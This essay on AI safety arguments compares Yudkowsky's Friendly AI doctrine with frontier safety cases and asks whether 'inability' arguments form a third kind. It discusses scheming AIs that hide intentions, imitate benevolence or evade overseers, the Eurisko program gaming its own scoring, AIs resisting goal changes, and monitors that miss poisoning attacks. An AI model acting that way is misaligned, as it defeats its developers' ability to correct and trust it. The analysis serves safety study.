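# Inability Arguments in AI Safety: A Third Option Between Good Goals and Restraints

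## The Friendly AI doctrine: safety from goals, not restraints

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. One way is to give a system good goals, so that it doesn't want to do the harm. Another is to restrain it with something outside its own goals that stops it from doing what it otherwise could, such as isolation from the internet or a person who monitors its output. An inability argument, by contrast, is a claim that the system cannot cause the harm in question, whatever its goals and even with no safeguards.

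The Friendly AI doctrine, an older position in the field, is the view that a powerful AI is safe because of its goals and not because of restraints. It left no obvious room for inability arguments. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) set it out at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody had built such an AI at the time, and the Institute had not yet begun to code its own.

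### One goal at the top

By Friendly AI (capitalized to mark the technical sense), he meant AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, in any system advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. He also had far more advanced systems in mind. A seed AI, his term for an AI that could rewrite its own code, might reach superintelligence within weeks or hours. He thought this was both the most likely outcome and the prudent one to plan for.

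In his design, an AI values supergoals for themselves and subgoals only because it predicts that they lead to a supergoal. Friendliness is the sole supergoal. For example, the AI improves its own code because it predicts that a more capable version will also be Friendly and will do more good. If it stopped predicting this, it would have no reason to improve itself. Friendliness therefore doesn't compete with the AI's other goals, because the AI finds a plan desirable only if it serves Friendliness.

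Programmers could easily spoil this. In Yudkowsky's example, they want a young AI to concentrate on long-term self-improvement instead of small favours for whoever is nearby. They would be wrong to make self-improvement a second supergoal with more weight than Friendliness. They should ask why they want the AI to improve, see that the improvement would benefit humanity later, and give the AI that reason.

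An obvious worry is that an AI with a fixed top goal would defend it against its own makers. Suppose an AI holds supergoals G1, G2 and G3 with certainty, and a programmer wants to delete G3. The AI would refuse, because after the change its future self would pursue only two of the three things it now cares about. Yudkowsky's remedy was to have the AI treat its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about what Friendliness really is, and treat what the programmers say as evidence on the question. This gives the AI a reason of its own to accept correction, which mattered because he thought it nearly certain that the programmers would make mistakes.

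### Why he rejected restraints

Yudkowsky's main argument concerns self-modification. A seed AI can read and change any of its own source code, so a feature survives repeated rewriting only if the AI's picture of itself includes that feature and its current goals give it a reason to keep it. If someone replaces the AI's fast sorting algorithm with a slow one, the AI will restore the fast one as soon as it notices. If someone also deletes every memory of the fast algorithm, the AI will eventually reinvent it. But the AI has no reason to restore a prohibition that serves none of its goals. It will remove the prohibition as dead code or correct it as an error, just as a mature AI would eventually fix a line of code that made it believe the sky is green. Yudkowsky therefore wrote in several places, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

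Yudkowsky cited a real case, Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko could alter its own rules for making discoveries. One rule it produced earned nearly the highest possible score by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever the program found a valuable conjecture. Lenat finally sealed off a small layer of code so that the rest of the program could not modify it. Yudkowsky accepted that this worked for Eurisko and would probably work in the early stages of any AI, but he did not think it would keep working.

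He argued that programmers who try to enforce rules on a maturing AI have to keep adding inhibitions to protect the earlier ones. Soon they have to fear every gain in the AI's understanding, because a smarter AI is more likely to see through the inhibitions. He called this the Adversarial Swamp.

Yudkowsky also questioned why people turn to restraints at all. He argued that they picture the AI as a captive who resents its work and waits for a chance to revolt, and he traced that picture to human evolution. Our ancestors lived in tribes where politics helped decide who got food and mates, so humans evolved to notice exploitation, resent it and sometimes overthrow the chief. He argued that such complex machinery would not appear in source code by accident, and that an AI without it would have no suppressed self resisting its orders.

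This removes one motive for restraints but does not show that AI is harmless, and he did not claim that it did. An AI with an unrelated goal might still turn the matter of the solar system, including human bodies, into computing hardware, because more hardware would help it achieve many different goals. Nine years later, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the danger as indifference, because people need scarce resources to survive and an AI may have other uses for those resources.

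His remaining reason is about intelligence, and he mostly assumed it rather than arguing for it. He ruled out any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or believing false information, because he thought such solutions may do very well in the short term but will fail in the long term. He also called it "conservative" to assume that nobody can forcibly constrain an AI, using the word as an engineer would. A conservative estimate of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative estimate of its load assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought AI designers should likewise assume that the AI can hide its thoughts and that no one will get the chance to shut it down.

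Yudkowsky also asked readers simply to accept that an unFriendly AI of more than human intelligence is probably a total loss for humanity, even in a basement with no internet access and only a text terminal. This is a planning assumption with very high stakes, and someone who thinks a good enough barrier might hold a smarter machine could reasonably ask for more justification. His argument from self-modification is better developed, but it applies only to a system that can rewrite itself, and he said that it concerned mature AIs, not young ones.

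### Control, conscience and consent

In Section 4.7 of the book, Yudkowsky warns anyone building such a machine against what he called the adversarial attitude, in which people treat an AI like a person they fear will betray them and pile up safeguards against things that would happen only long after the AI had gone wrong. Much of the debate he had seen took the form of stories about a contract with the Devil, in which someone wishes for renewed youth and becomes an infant, so the next person tries to word the wish more carefully.

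Yudkowsky thought that builders, instead of trying to word their wishes carefully, should pass on to the AI whatever in them produced those wishes, until the AI arrives at the same wishes unprompted. He called this unity of will. He reasoned that a wish a mind forms for itself comes with the context and common sense that fix its meaning, which a wish imposed by someone else lacks. When you decide to cross a street, for example, you do not worry that you will take "crossing" to mean paving it over. He wrote that a programmer who starts to think in terms of "controlling" the AI, rather than cooperating with it against the chance of a malfunction, loses their "Friendship programmer's license".

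Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point more soberly in their 2010 paper. Gandhi does not want to kill people, so he would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. In the same way, they argued, most AIs that can correctly foresee the results of changing themselves will keep the goals they have. The task is therefore to pick, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to add "an extra conscience module that constrains the AI despite its preferences". The Gandhi argument applies to goals in general, so an AI with a bad goal would guard it just as firmly. They added that such an AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. On this view, nearly everything depends on getting the goals right before the AI can protect them.

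Yudkowsky did want safeguards, provided that the AI could agree to them. He wrote that a young AI will probably be less trustworthy than a human because it is new and untested. A Friendly AI that judged itself as it would judge another AI of the same design ought to reach the same conclusion. A bug, or radiation that flips one bit in memory, could turn it into something that it would itself regard as unFriendly. By the AI's own standards, then, a safeguard is worth having if it hampers a Friendly AI slightly and an unFriendly one severely.

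One such safeguard was a human-readable record of the AI's thoughts, kept on storage that the AI could not alter. It would capture an intention to deceive before the AI could hide it. The ambitious version was a "flight recorder" that logged every input and the exact clock tick at which it arrived. With fully predictable hardware, engineers could use this log to reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. An AI with something to hide would then have to defeat both existing inspection tools and any invented later. He expected the recorder to cost more than the Institute could afford at the start, but thought it better to have one than not.

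For primitive self-improving programs he went further and proposed a tripwire. If a program normally makes about 1,000 self-improvements a day, a few lines of code can page the programmers and shut it down once it makes 50,000 within 24 hours. He admitted that the counter would miss a sudden jump in the quality of the improvements. The tripwire works without the program's agreement, so it is a restraint in the ordinary sense. The doctrine permits restraints as a precaution in case the goals have gone wrong, but forbids relying on them to make a powerful AI safe.

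### Frontier models and the case for their safety

The AI systems that now cause concern are made differently. A language model is a program that developers train on an enormous body of text until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. They then train it further, partly on people's judgements of its answers, to make it useful and well behaved. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Both get their dispositions from training rather than from a supergoal that someone writes into them, and developers learn what those dispositions are largely by observing how the systems behave. The most capable general-purpose systems are called frontier AI.

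Developers have adopted safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and reducing the risks of these systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counted sixteen companies that had promised to publish one before an international AI summit in 2025, and four that had already done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the smaller firm Magic. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, such as enough skill in biology to help someone make a weapon, at which the developer has said it will require stronger protections. To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer runs dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that would make serious harm possible, but not whether it would choose to.

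Buhl and colleagues recommended using safety cases to explain why a system should be considered safe, since thresholds and test results alone do not. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail. These industries used to treat safety as a matter of following design rules, until accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that the rules made companies think hard enough about their own systems. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

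A safety case has four parts, and the paper illustrates them with an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account:

- The objective is the standard of safety to meet. In the illustration, the system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more.
- The argument explains why the system meets the standard. Here it consists of claims that the system falls short of certain dangerous abilities.
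- The evidence supports the argument, and includes test results and a report by outside testers who probed the model for dangerous behaviour.
- The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who has access and how much the system may improve before the developer must write a new case.

Buhl and colleagues did not claim that such a safety case would be sound. They also reported critics' objections that safety cases give false assurance, because good ones are very hard to write or review, and that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

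Developers can make the argument in different ways. For future systems with much more dangerous abilities, the paper suggests arguing either that effective safeguards are in place or that the system will not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky would have recognised both arguments, since many safeguards, such as monitoring, are restraints, and the claim that a system able to do harm will not do it is a claim about its dispositions, which is close to what he meant by Friendliness. For the systems of 2024, Buhl and colleagues instead proposed that a developer could argue that the system was not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. They wrote that this argument was already implicit in the frameworks that companies had published.

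Inability arguments are hard to place in the Friendly AI doctrine. Yudkowsky contrasted an AI that wants the right things with an AI that someone tries to restrain, and argued that only good goals would work. From 2023, companies with some of the most capable AI systems published policies that implicitly based their case for safety on what a system was unable to do, rather than on its goals or restraints. Yudkowsky's book touches on this possibility in a sentence that rules out solutions relying on limited intelligence, though he grants there that they might function very well in the short term.

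## What an inability argument claims, and whether it is a third kind

The argument from weakness that Buhl and colleagues found implicit in company frameworks is one of several a developer can make. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted these arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Researchers had already asked developers for evidence that their systems were safe, and a proposed California law would have required it, but nobody had spelled out what the evidence should look like.

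### The robber and the diamond

Clymer and colleagues introduced the four kinds with a story about a robber and a diamond. The robber stands for the AI system, and stealing the diamond stands for any outcome the developer must rule out, such as a disaster that kills thousands of people.

Suppose the robber is an infant who cannot walk yet. The diamond is safe even on an open shelf, and nobody needs to know whether the infant wants it. Similarly, an inability argument is that AI systems cannot cause unacceptable outcomes, in the paper's words, "in any realistic setting". Those settings include unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, and cases where anyone can download a system's weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) and run it without restrictions. Clymer and colleagues thought the systems of early 2024 were incapable in this way. Tests strongly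 suggested that those systems could not develop biological weapons on their own, escape to an unmonitored server, or earn enough money to keep copying themselves across the internet.

Now suppose the robber is a grown man in jail. He could steal the diamond if he were free, so the diamond's safety depends on the jail. In a control argument, the developer grants that the system might do harm if unrestricted, but claims that the restraints in place prevent it. For example, a system with open internet access might be able to develop a weapon of mass destruction, but monitoring stops it from doing so.

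In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is free and able to take the diamond but won't, because he is strongly committed to obeying the law. The developer claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but reliably avoids doing so.

With deference, the owner stops assessing the robber. He hires a security firm and takes the manager's word that the diamond is safe. Likewise, people might one day accept an AI adviser's judgement that another AI system is safe, provided the adviser is honest and judges at least as well as they do. Clymer and colleagues thought systems of the time fell far short of this.

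### What each argument leaves open

The arguments differ in what a developer can leave unknown.

| Argument | Whose goals matter | Surroundings | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | Nobody's: the system and its users may want anything | Any realistic setting, with no safeguards | The system lacks the ability to cause the harm |
| Control | Those of the parts that the developer trusts; the rest may want anything | The restraints actually in place | The untrusted parts cannot get past the restraints |
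| Trustworthiness | The system's own | Every setting the system will meet in use | The system behaves as intended in all of them |
| Deference | The AI advisers' | Whatever the advisers assess | The advisers judge well and report honestly |

An inability argument makes fewer assumptions than an argument from good goals or restraints. It assumes only limits on what the system can do, so it has to hold for every goal that the system or its users might have. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) built the template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* around this kind of argument because they thought no other was simpler or better understood.

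A control argument also allows for the worst goals, but usually not in every model. Clymer and colleagues describe an agent and a second model, a watchdog, that checks its work. The developer assumes that the agent and its user are both looking for the best way to cause a catastrophe, and that the watchdog is reliable. But the watchdog's reliability depends on how it behaves, so the developer needs a trustworthiness argument for it.

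Unlike an inability argument, a trustworthiness argument places no limit on the system's capability, but it requires the developer to know how the system behaves, including on rare inputs that no tester tried. Together, users may also put far more effort into making the system misbehave than the testers did.

Control arguments require secure weights, because a thief could run the model without the restraints. Trustworthiness arguments do too, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to behave differently. An inability argument still holds after a theft, as long as the thief cannot easily add the missing ability. It is therefore the only one of the four kinds of argument that could justify publishing a model's weights for anyone to use and alter.

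Developers can also combine the arguments. Anthropic had promised to secure a model's weights in specific ways if the model could survive and replicate on the internet. Clymer and colleagues restated the reasoning behind this promise to say that the systems are probably safe if either they cannot replicate on their own, or their weights are secure and their actions on the company's servers are well enough monitored. A company that can show inability therefore does not need the security or the monitoring for this purpose.

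Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and finally on deference. They rated testing for dangerous abilities, the main way of arguing inability, as "weak" in scalability, meaning that it would not carry over to a system that could automate at least half of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in one of the ten largest economies. Such a system would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities, like supporting itself on the internet.

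### Three factors in the risk from scheming

The trade between ability and goals is easier to see with numbers. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, looked at one danger in particular. By scheming they meant that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They split the risk into three factors:

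P(harm through scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, given that it can) × P(harm, given that it schemes)

The factors multiply because a system cannot cause harm through scheming unless it schemes, and cannot scheme unless it is able to. P(can scheme) measures how unsure the assessors are, since a particular system either has the ability or lacks it. Balesni and colleagues offered the formula mainly as a way to organise the reasoning, and warned that any numbers produced with current methods would very likely be badly calibrated.

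Inability can lower two of the probabilities in this formula. If a system is unable to scheme, P(can scheme) is small. To scheme, it would have to realise that someone with opposing goals has power over whether it gets what it wants, and then play along while biding its time, evade or disempower its overseers, or try to change their goals. If a system is unable to do harm, P(harm, given that it schemes) is small, even with nobody trying to stop it. For example, it might be unable to break into the company's servers or talk an official into a disastrous decision.

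A small child who cannot reach the shelf cannot take the diamond, whereas one who cannot keep a secret may well take it, but someone will notice. Balesni and colleagues say that inability to scheme makes harmful behaviour "easy to catch", which is reassuring only if someone is there to catch it. An argument from inability to scheme therefore relies on oversight, while an argument from inability to do harm does not. Inability to scheme also does not rule out harms that don't involve scheming. A malicious person could train a model to plant security flaws in important software even if the model could never have thought of the plan. Balesni and colleagues therefore wanted a separate argument to cover such cases, for instance that nobody had tampered with the training data.

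Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 2% chance that a system can scheme, a 50% chance that it would if it could, and a 50% chance that its scheming would end in serious harm. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The reviewer uses 50% for the last two because they don't know how likely either is, but the risk is still fairly low because the system probably cannot scheme.

A year later the developer has a better system, and the reviewer is 95% sure that it can scheme. If nothing else changes, the risk is 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5, or nearly 24%. To bring the risk back to 0.5% while P(harm, given that it schemes) stays at 50%, the chance that the system will scheme has to fall to about 1%, since 0.005 ÷ (0.95 × 0.5) is roughly 0.0105. The reviewer didn't need a view about the old system's goals, but now has to be about 99% sure that the new system will not scheme, so the argument for safety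 depends on the system's goals instead of its abilities.

It could have passed to restraints instead. If the reviewer still has no idea about the system's goals, then by the same arithmetic the chance of harm from scheming must fall to about 1%. Balesni and colleagues preferred this route. They thought a safety case shouldn't rest mainly on showing that a system has good goals, because there was too little agreement on how to show it.

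They illustrated it with an invented example. An AI company wants to use an agent to build training data for other models, and the agent could poison that data. The agent does well on tests of scheming ability, and when testers tell it to attempt the attack in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time. These results rule out both kinds of inability argument, so the company adds monitoring. In the final version, the automatic monitor misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% get through. Half of these fail because the agent makes a mistake, which leaves about 0.75%. If that figure replaces the 50% chance of harm for the invented system above, the risk becomes 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.0075, or about 0.36%, even though the system's goals are still unknown.

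The original 0.5% also makes the inability argument look stronger than it is. Strictly, an inability argument has to hold for any goals and without safeguards, so the reviewer should set the other two factors to 1. From the system's inability to scheme alone, the reviewer can then conclude only that the risk is at most 2%. The rest of the reduction comes from guesses about the system's goals and about how much harm its scheming would do. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. To meet that through inability alone, the reviewer would have to be 99.9% sure that the system can't scheme.

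### Is inability just another restraint?

An inability argument at first appears to fit neither category in the Friendly AI doctrine's contrast between good goals and restraints, because nobody needs to know what the infant robber wants or to hold him back.

Several of Yudkowsky's objections to restraints don't apply to inability arguments. A self-modifying AI might delete a prohibition, but a missing skill gives it nothing to delete. A developer who relies on inability also has no inhibitions that must be protected by adding others.

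Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, divided the territory differently. He distinguished methods that limit an AI's capabilities from methods that shape its motivation. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in effective altruism, sum this up as the difference between restricting what an AI can do and restricting what it wants to do. In chapter 9 of his book, Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, listed four kinds of capability control:

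- Boxing puts the system in an environment where it is "unable to cause harm".
- Incentive methods give it strong reasons of its own not to misbehave.
- Stunting reduces its internal capabilities.
- Tripwires detect attempts to break out or cross a line, and react to them.

Bostrom groups stunting, which makes a system safe by making it weak, with boxing and tripwires. His scheme has only two kinds of safety, and inability belongs to the same kind as restraints.

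This counts for less than it seems to, because Bostrom was classifying things a builder can do, while Clymer and colleagues were classifying reasons to believe a system is safe. Stunting makes a system weaker than it would otherwise have been. Nobody had to stunt the language models of early 2024 to prevent them from developing a weapon on their own, because they never had that ability. An inability argument works equally well whether a system is weak by nature or because its developer deliberately removed a skill, and stunting is just one way to make its conclusion true.

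A more serious objection is that inability arguments resemble control arguments. Clymer and colleagues write that a control argument applies "the same structure of argument from inability", with the restraints added. Balesni and colleagues call control arguments a form of inability argument. If we remove the guard from the jail, then the bars, then the lock, and the robber still cannot reach the diamond, the control argument has become an inability argument. In that sense, an inability argument is a special case of a control argument, one with no restraints.

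The special case has advantages because there is nothing left for anyone to bypass, switch off or steal. But inability and control both depend on the system's abilities staying below some level, so both can fail when it improves, even if its goals stay the same. Trustworthiness need not have this weakness. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, makes a similar point. It says that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, much as slowing down AI research would, though it allows that this may be too pessimistic. One reader in the discussion recalled Bostrom's worry that it is hard to stunt an AI enough that it cannot improve itself while keeping it useful.

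Whether inability is a third kind depends on why we are classifying safety arguments. A developer deciding what evidence to collect should treat it as separate, because it requires testing the AI's abilities without studying its motives or testing barriers. Someone asking how long a safety argument will last should group it with restraints. Yudkowsky was asking how long such an argument would last when he ruled out relying on an AI's limited intelligence in 2001.

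### Yudkowsky's own threefold division

In *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky later distinguished three ways of getting good outcomes from a sufficiently advanced AI, using internet access as an example. Inability might at first seem to be one of them.

An AI that its builders have successfully *directed* will do good things with full internet access, because it wants to do good and understands which actions are harmful. A *limited* AI that is suddenly connected to the internet will not use it, because its programmers have not approved the internet as something for it to think about. Builders who *oppose* an AI disconnect it from the internet and put its processors in a metal cage. They hope even an AI that wants to get out cannot produce mobile-phone signals by varying how it uses its memory.

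Limiting resembles inability because nothing outside the AI holds it back. But the limited AI might be able to do harm online. It stays out because its builders gave it a disposition not to act in areas they haven't approved. In the robber story, this would be a man who never enters a room until someone has told him he may. The page warns against relying on the AI "to be unable to reach the Internet". Designers should instead plan as though the AI will get access at some unpredictable time, so that its good behaviour doesn't depend on lacking a connection.

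A weak AI with an internet connection, bad goals and too little skill to do any damage fits none of the three categories. Its builders have not directed it well, it isn't staying out of unapproved areas, and nobody is opposing it. Arbital suggests a possible fourth category, stabilizing, for problems such as memory leaks, which an advanced AI would fix by itself and a less advanced one might not. Arbital mentions running an AI in an "insufficiently-advanced mode" here, but the category concerns engineering faults, not whether the AI is strong enough to hurt anyone. The gap is not surprising, since the distinction was about sufficiently advanced AI.

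Arbital also gives a reason why Yudkowsky would have disliked even a sound inability argument. Under his non-adversarial principle, developers of an artificial general intelligence should never build a computation that tries to hurt people and then try to stop it. He pictured an agent as a search for actions that serve its goals, and held that an AI should not search at all in areas where it is not safe. He accepted ensuring that such a search finds nothing only as a second line of defence.

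An inability argument holds whatever the system wants, so it holds even for a system that is searching for ways to hurt people but is too incompetent to find any. That is the kind of search he wanted to avoid. The principle forbids building a system that runs such a search and then trying to stop it, and the developer here may be doing only the first. A supporter of inability arguments could reply that a failed search does no harm, and that nobody can yet check a system's goals well enough to rule such searches out. That reply holds only as long as the search keeps failing.

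### Refusal, missing access and expert hands

It is often hard to tell whether a claim that a system "cannot" do something is an inability claim. The definition suggests asking whether the harm would become possible if whatever prevents it were removed.

Developers train language models to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a model that always refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might seem unable to explain it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to treating refusal as inability. It draws on a review of 112 studies to classify the claims, arguments and evidence used in AI safety cases. One category is the "intrinsic" argument, which rests on properties inside the model. In the paper's example, the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and alignment training makes it refuse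 disallowed requests in every scenario tested.

These two statements do not support each other. If the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, the refusals are unnecessary, and if it can, they are not enough because modification could remove them. The test is to train the model to stop refusing and see what it knows. If it then explains how to make the nerve agent, it had the knowledge all along and the refusals were only hiding it. Refusal is evidence for trustworthiness, and Clymer and colleagues classify it that way, giving resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) as an example of trustworthy behaviour.

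Lee and colleagues drew a different boundary, between mechanisms inside the model and mechanisms around it, and wrote that refusal through an external filter or wrapper belongs with control. That distinction is sensible for engineers, since a filter and a trained habit fail in different ways, but it doesn't separate being unable from being unwilling. They also say that they intended their categories to overlap. Even so, a safety case can't establish inability by citing refusals.

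The test has no sharp boundary, because retraining can add abilities as well as uncover them. Brief training that removes a model's habit of refusing mostly reveals what it already knew. A year of training on chemistry textbooks would teach it new things, so testing it afterwards would reveal little about the original model's abilities. A developer has to judge how much modification between these two cases counts as realistic.

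Suppose a company runs a capable model on machines with no outside connection and argues that the model cannot attack anyone's network. Lee and colleagues class this argument as control, under "access-limited" claims. The test gives the same result, because if the model can attack networks once someone connects it, the missing connection had prevented the attacks.

Balesni and colleagues make the case harder by allowing an inability argument to be "limited to a given deployment setting". Their example is a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that a company uses only to sort items into categories, with no space to write out its reasoning. The model could not persuade anyone in that job, but only because of the job's limits. Giving it a chat window would remove the inability. An inability argument that holds only in one setting is a control argument in which the setting is the restraint,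 and the developer has to show that the model will stay in that setting.

Some missing access does count as inability. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model whose design and training data show that it cannot process audio, whatever its surroundings. They add that arguments from missing access weaken as systems become more autonomous, since a highly autonomous system could get the access without its operator intending it. If a model can get onto the internet by itself, its lack of access is a restraint it can remove, and Yudkowsky's objections apply in full.

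A model might be unable to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, yet able to help a trained virologist past the one step she could not solve. In that case the user's intentions matter far more than the model's goals, so an inability argument has to hold for both.

Clymer and colleagues define an AI system as causing a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. By this definition, a model that helps the virologist make a weapon causes the harm if she was stuck without its help, but not if she could have made the weapon alone. The same answer from the same model can therefore count as dangerous or harmless depending on who asked.

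Goemans and colleagues dealt with this by stating inability claims relative to a particular attacker. In their template for cyberattacks, each risk model names an attacker, a method of attack and a target. One example is whether the system could help someone with general technical skill but no expertise to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They recommend starting with the risk models that need the least sophisticated abilities, reasoning that a system too weak for these is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. The virologist may be an exception, because helping an expert with one hard step may require less ability than guiding a beginner through all the easy ones.

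A developer might truthfully say that its model cannot enable a beginner to make a biological weapon, but this inability claim does not cover experts. For experts, the developer could argue that very few virologists want to kill people, which is a claim about human motives, or it could check who its users are before giving them access, which is a restraint. Checking users would not keep experts out if the developer published the model's weights, because anyone could then download them.

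## How an inability argument is built and what it must assume

Nobody can safely test whether an AI model could help a beginner attack a power grid. A developer who wants to show that it could not has to break that claim into smaller ones, each narrow enough for a test result or an expert's judgement to support. Goemans and colleagues did this for cyberattacks, using a hypothetical model. They offered their template as a proof of concept and warned that some of its claims could be false for a real system.

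Their notation has four main parts:

- A claim is a statement about the world, such as that the model cannot help anyone break into a computer.
- An argument is a step that supports a claim with narrower claims. The developer might split a claim into parts, one for each way the model could help an attacker. Or the developer might swap a claim for a similar one that is easier to check, such as replacing "is bad at finding security holes" with "fails these tests on finding security holes".
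- Evidence supports the narrowest claims directly.
- A defeater is a stated reason why the case could fail despite the evidence.

Every argument also depends on a side-claim. When a developer splits a claim into parts, the side-claim is that the parts cover everything that matters. When a developer replaces one claim with another, the side-claim is that the second is a fair guide to the first. Most weak points in an inability argument are side-claims.

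### From the overall claim to a test score

The top-level claim in the cyber template is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A full safety case would also make similar claims about weapons and loss of control, and argue that several acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable one. Goemans and colleagues left that part out. They also left "unacceptable" to judgement, because tying test scores to a numerical level of risk would imply more precision than anyone has.

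One inability argument divides cyber risk into conventional attacks, which use techniques that people already understand, and novel attacks, which don't resemble anything known. Every attack is one or the other, so the split leaves no gap. For conventional attacks, the argument lists risk models, each specifying an attacker, a method and a target, and bases tests of the AI model on them.

The one branch worked out in full is the claim that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above in attacks on critical national infrastructure. The non-expert might be a data analyst or an engineer. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience or is a less skilled hacker for hire. Both have up to $1,000 and several weeks, so skill is the main thing the model would have to supply.

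The next component is the proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. The template has two sets, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them. Both consist of capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in a computer system. Marking is simple because the player either finds the flag or doesn't. The challenges might range in difficulty from identifying which file in a program contains a flaw to finding a flaw that no existing tool can detect.

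To interpret a model's score, testers need to know how well a non-expert and an apprentice do on the same challenges using only internet search. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this by experiment, but they note that volunteers may lack the motives and practical constraints of real attackers.

The developer must also choose the evaluation settings. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the challenges with the model's help through a chat window. This is the closest measure of how much the model helps a non-expert, but these experiments are expensive and hard to run well. In automated tests, the model works through the challenges as an agent, either alone or with a person giving hints and adjusting the software around it. These tests address a different risk, that an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent from the model that does better than the attacker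 could by chatting with it.

The branch ends in a claim that a test result can settle. The claim is that the system did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the challenges about finding weaknesses, during automated tests with human oversight. A second reviewer checks the result for mistakes. The wording is slightly too generous, because a system that matched the baseline would pass, yet might well give a non-expert an apprentice's skill. The limit should be lower than the baseline.

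Goemans and colleagues attached defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail, to its steps. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose challenges that the model does badly on. A combined score might hide an ability that depends on several skills working together. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, which would leave gaps in the list of risk models. Hostile states may have private collections of software flaws and could use them to train a model further than the evaluators did.

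In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had 50 simulated experts, all copies of the small language model GPT-4o-mini, estimate the chance that each of these doubts would hold. The panel put all but one of the eight between 62% and 73%. Agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence, and Barrett and colleagues expected developers to reduce most of the doubts with further work.

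Their calculation uses a fragment of the template with only seven components, all of which must be true. For 95% confidence in the fragment's conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. A complete case has many more components. The calculation treats the components as independent, and a developer could ease the requirement by supporting the same claim with several different lines of evidence.

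### Attacks that nobody has thought of

Testers cannot write a challenge for an attack that nobody has imagined, so for novel attacks Goemans and colleagues relied on monitoring after release instead of testing. The developer has to provide evidence that it is watching how people use the model and what attackers are doing more widely, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the system offline quickly in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues added that earlier language models had not led to novel attacks, and that it was speculative whether later ones would.

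This part of the template describes a restraint rather than an inability argument. The developer does not know whether the model could enable a new kind of attack, and relies on people to notice one and switch the model off. An inability argument is meant to hold even after the model's weights are published, but a developer who publishes them cannot use this half of the template, because it cannot recall the copies. Goemans and colleagues say that such a developer may have to foresee more of the risks.

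They also saw that harm could come faster than monitoring could catch it, and that a company has strong reasons not to shut down a product it is selling. Barrett and colleagues tried to put numbers on this. In their version, the developer must find a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. That depends on three claims, including that monitoring detects every such attack within a day. They gave the claims made-up probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to about 43%. They especially doubted the detection claim, because attackers try to avoid notice and sometimes exploit a weakness for a long time before anyone discovers it.

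If some doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer is supposed to estimate the resulting risk and decide whether to accept it. But nobody can describe the attacks in question, so nobody can say how likely or harmful they are. Barrett and colleagues suggested putting more weight on resilience, the world's ability to absorb such an attack, than on prediction.

### What the developer has to assume

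The cyber template is one example of a more general pattern. Clymer and colleagues reduced inability arguments based on testing to five subclaims:

1. If a system cannot do the proxy tasks, it cannot carry out the dangerous strategies that the testers have identified.
2. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is brief further training, to do them.
3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
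4. The system will still fail as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as it is in use.
5. The testers are about as good at finding harmful strategies as the system and its users would be.

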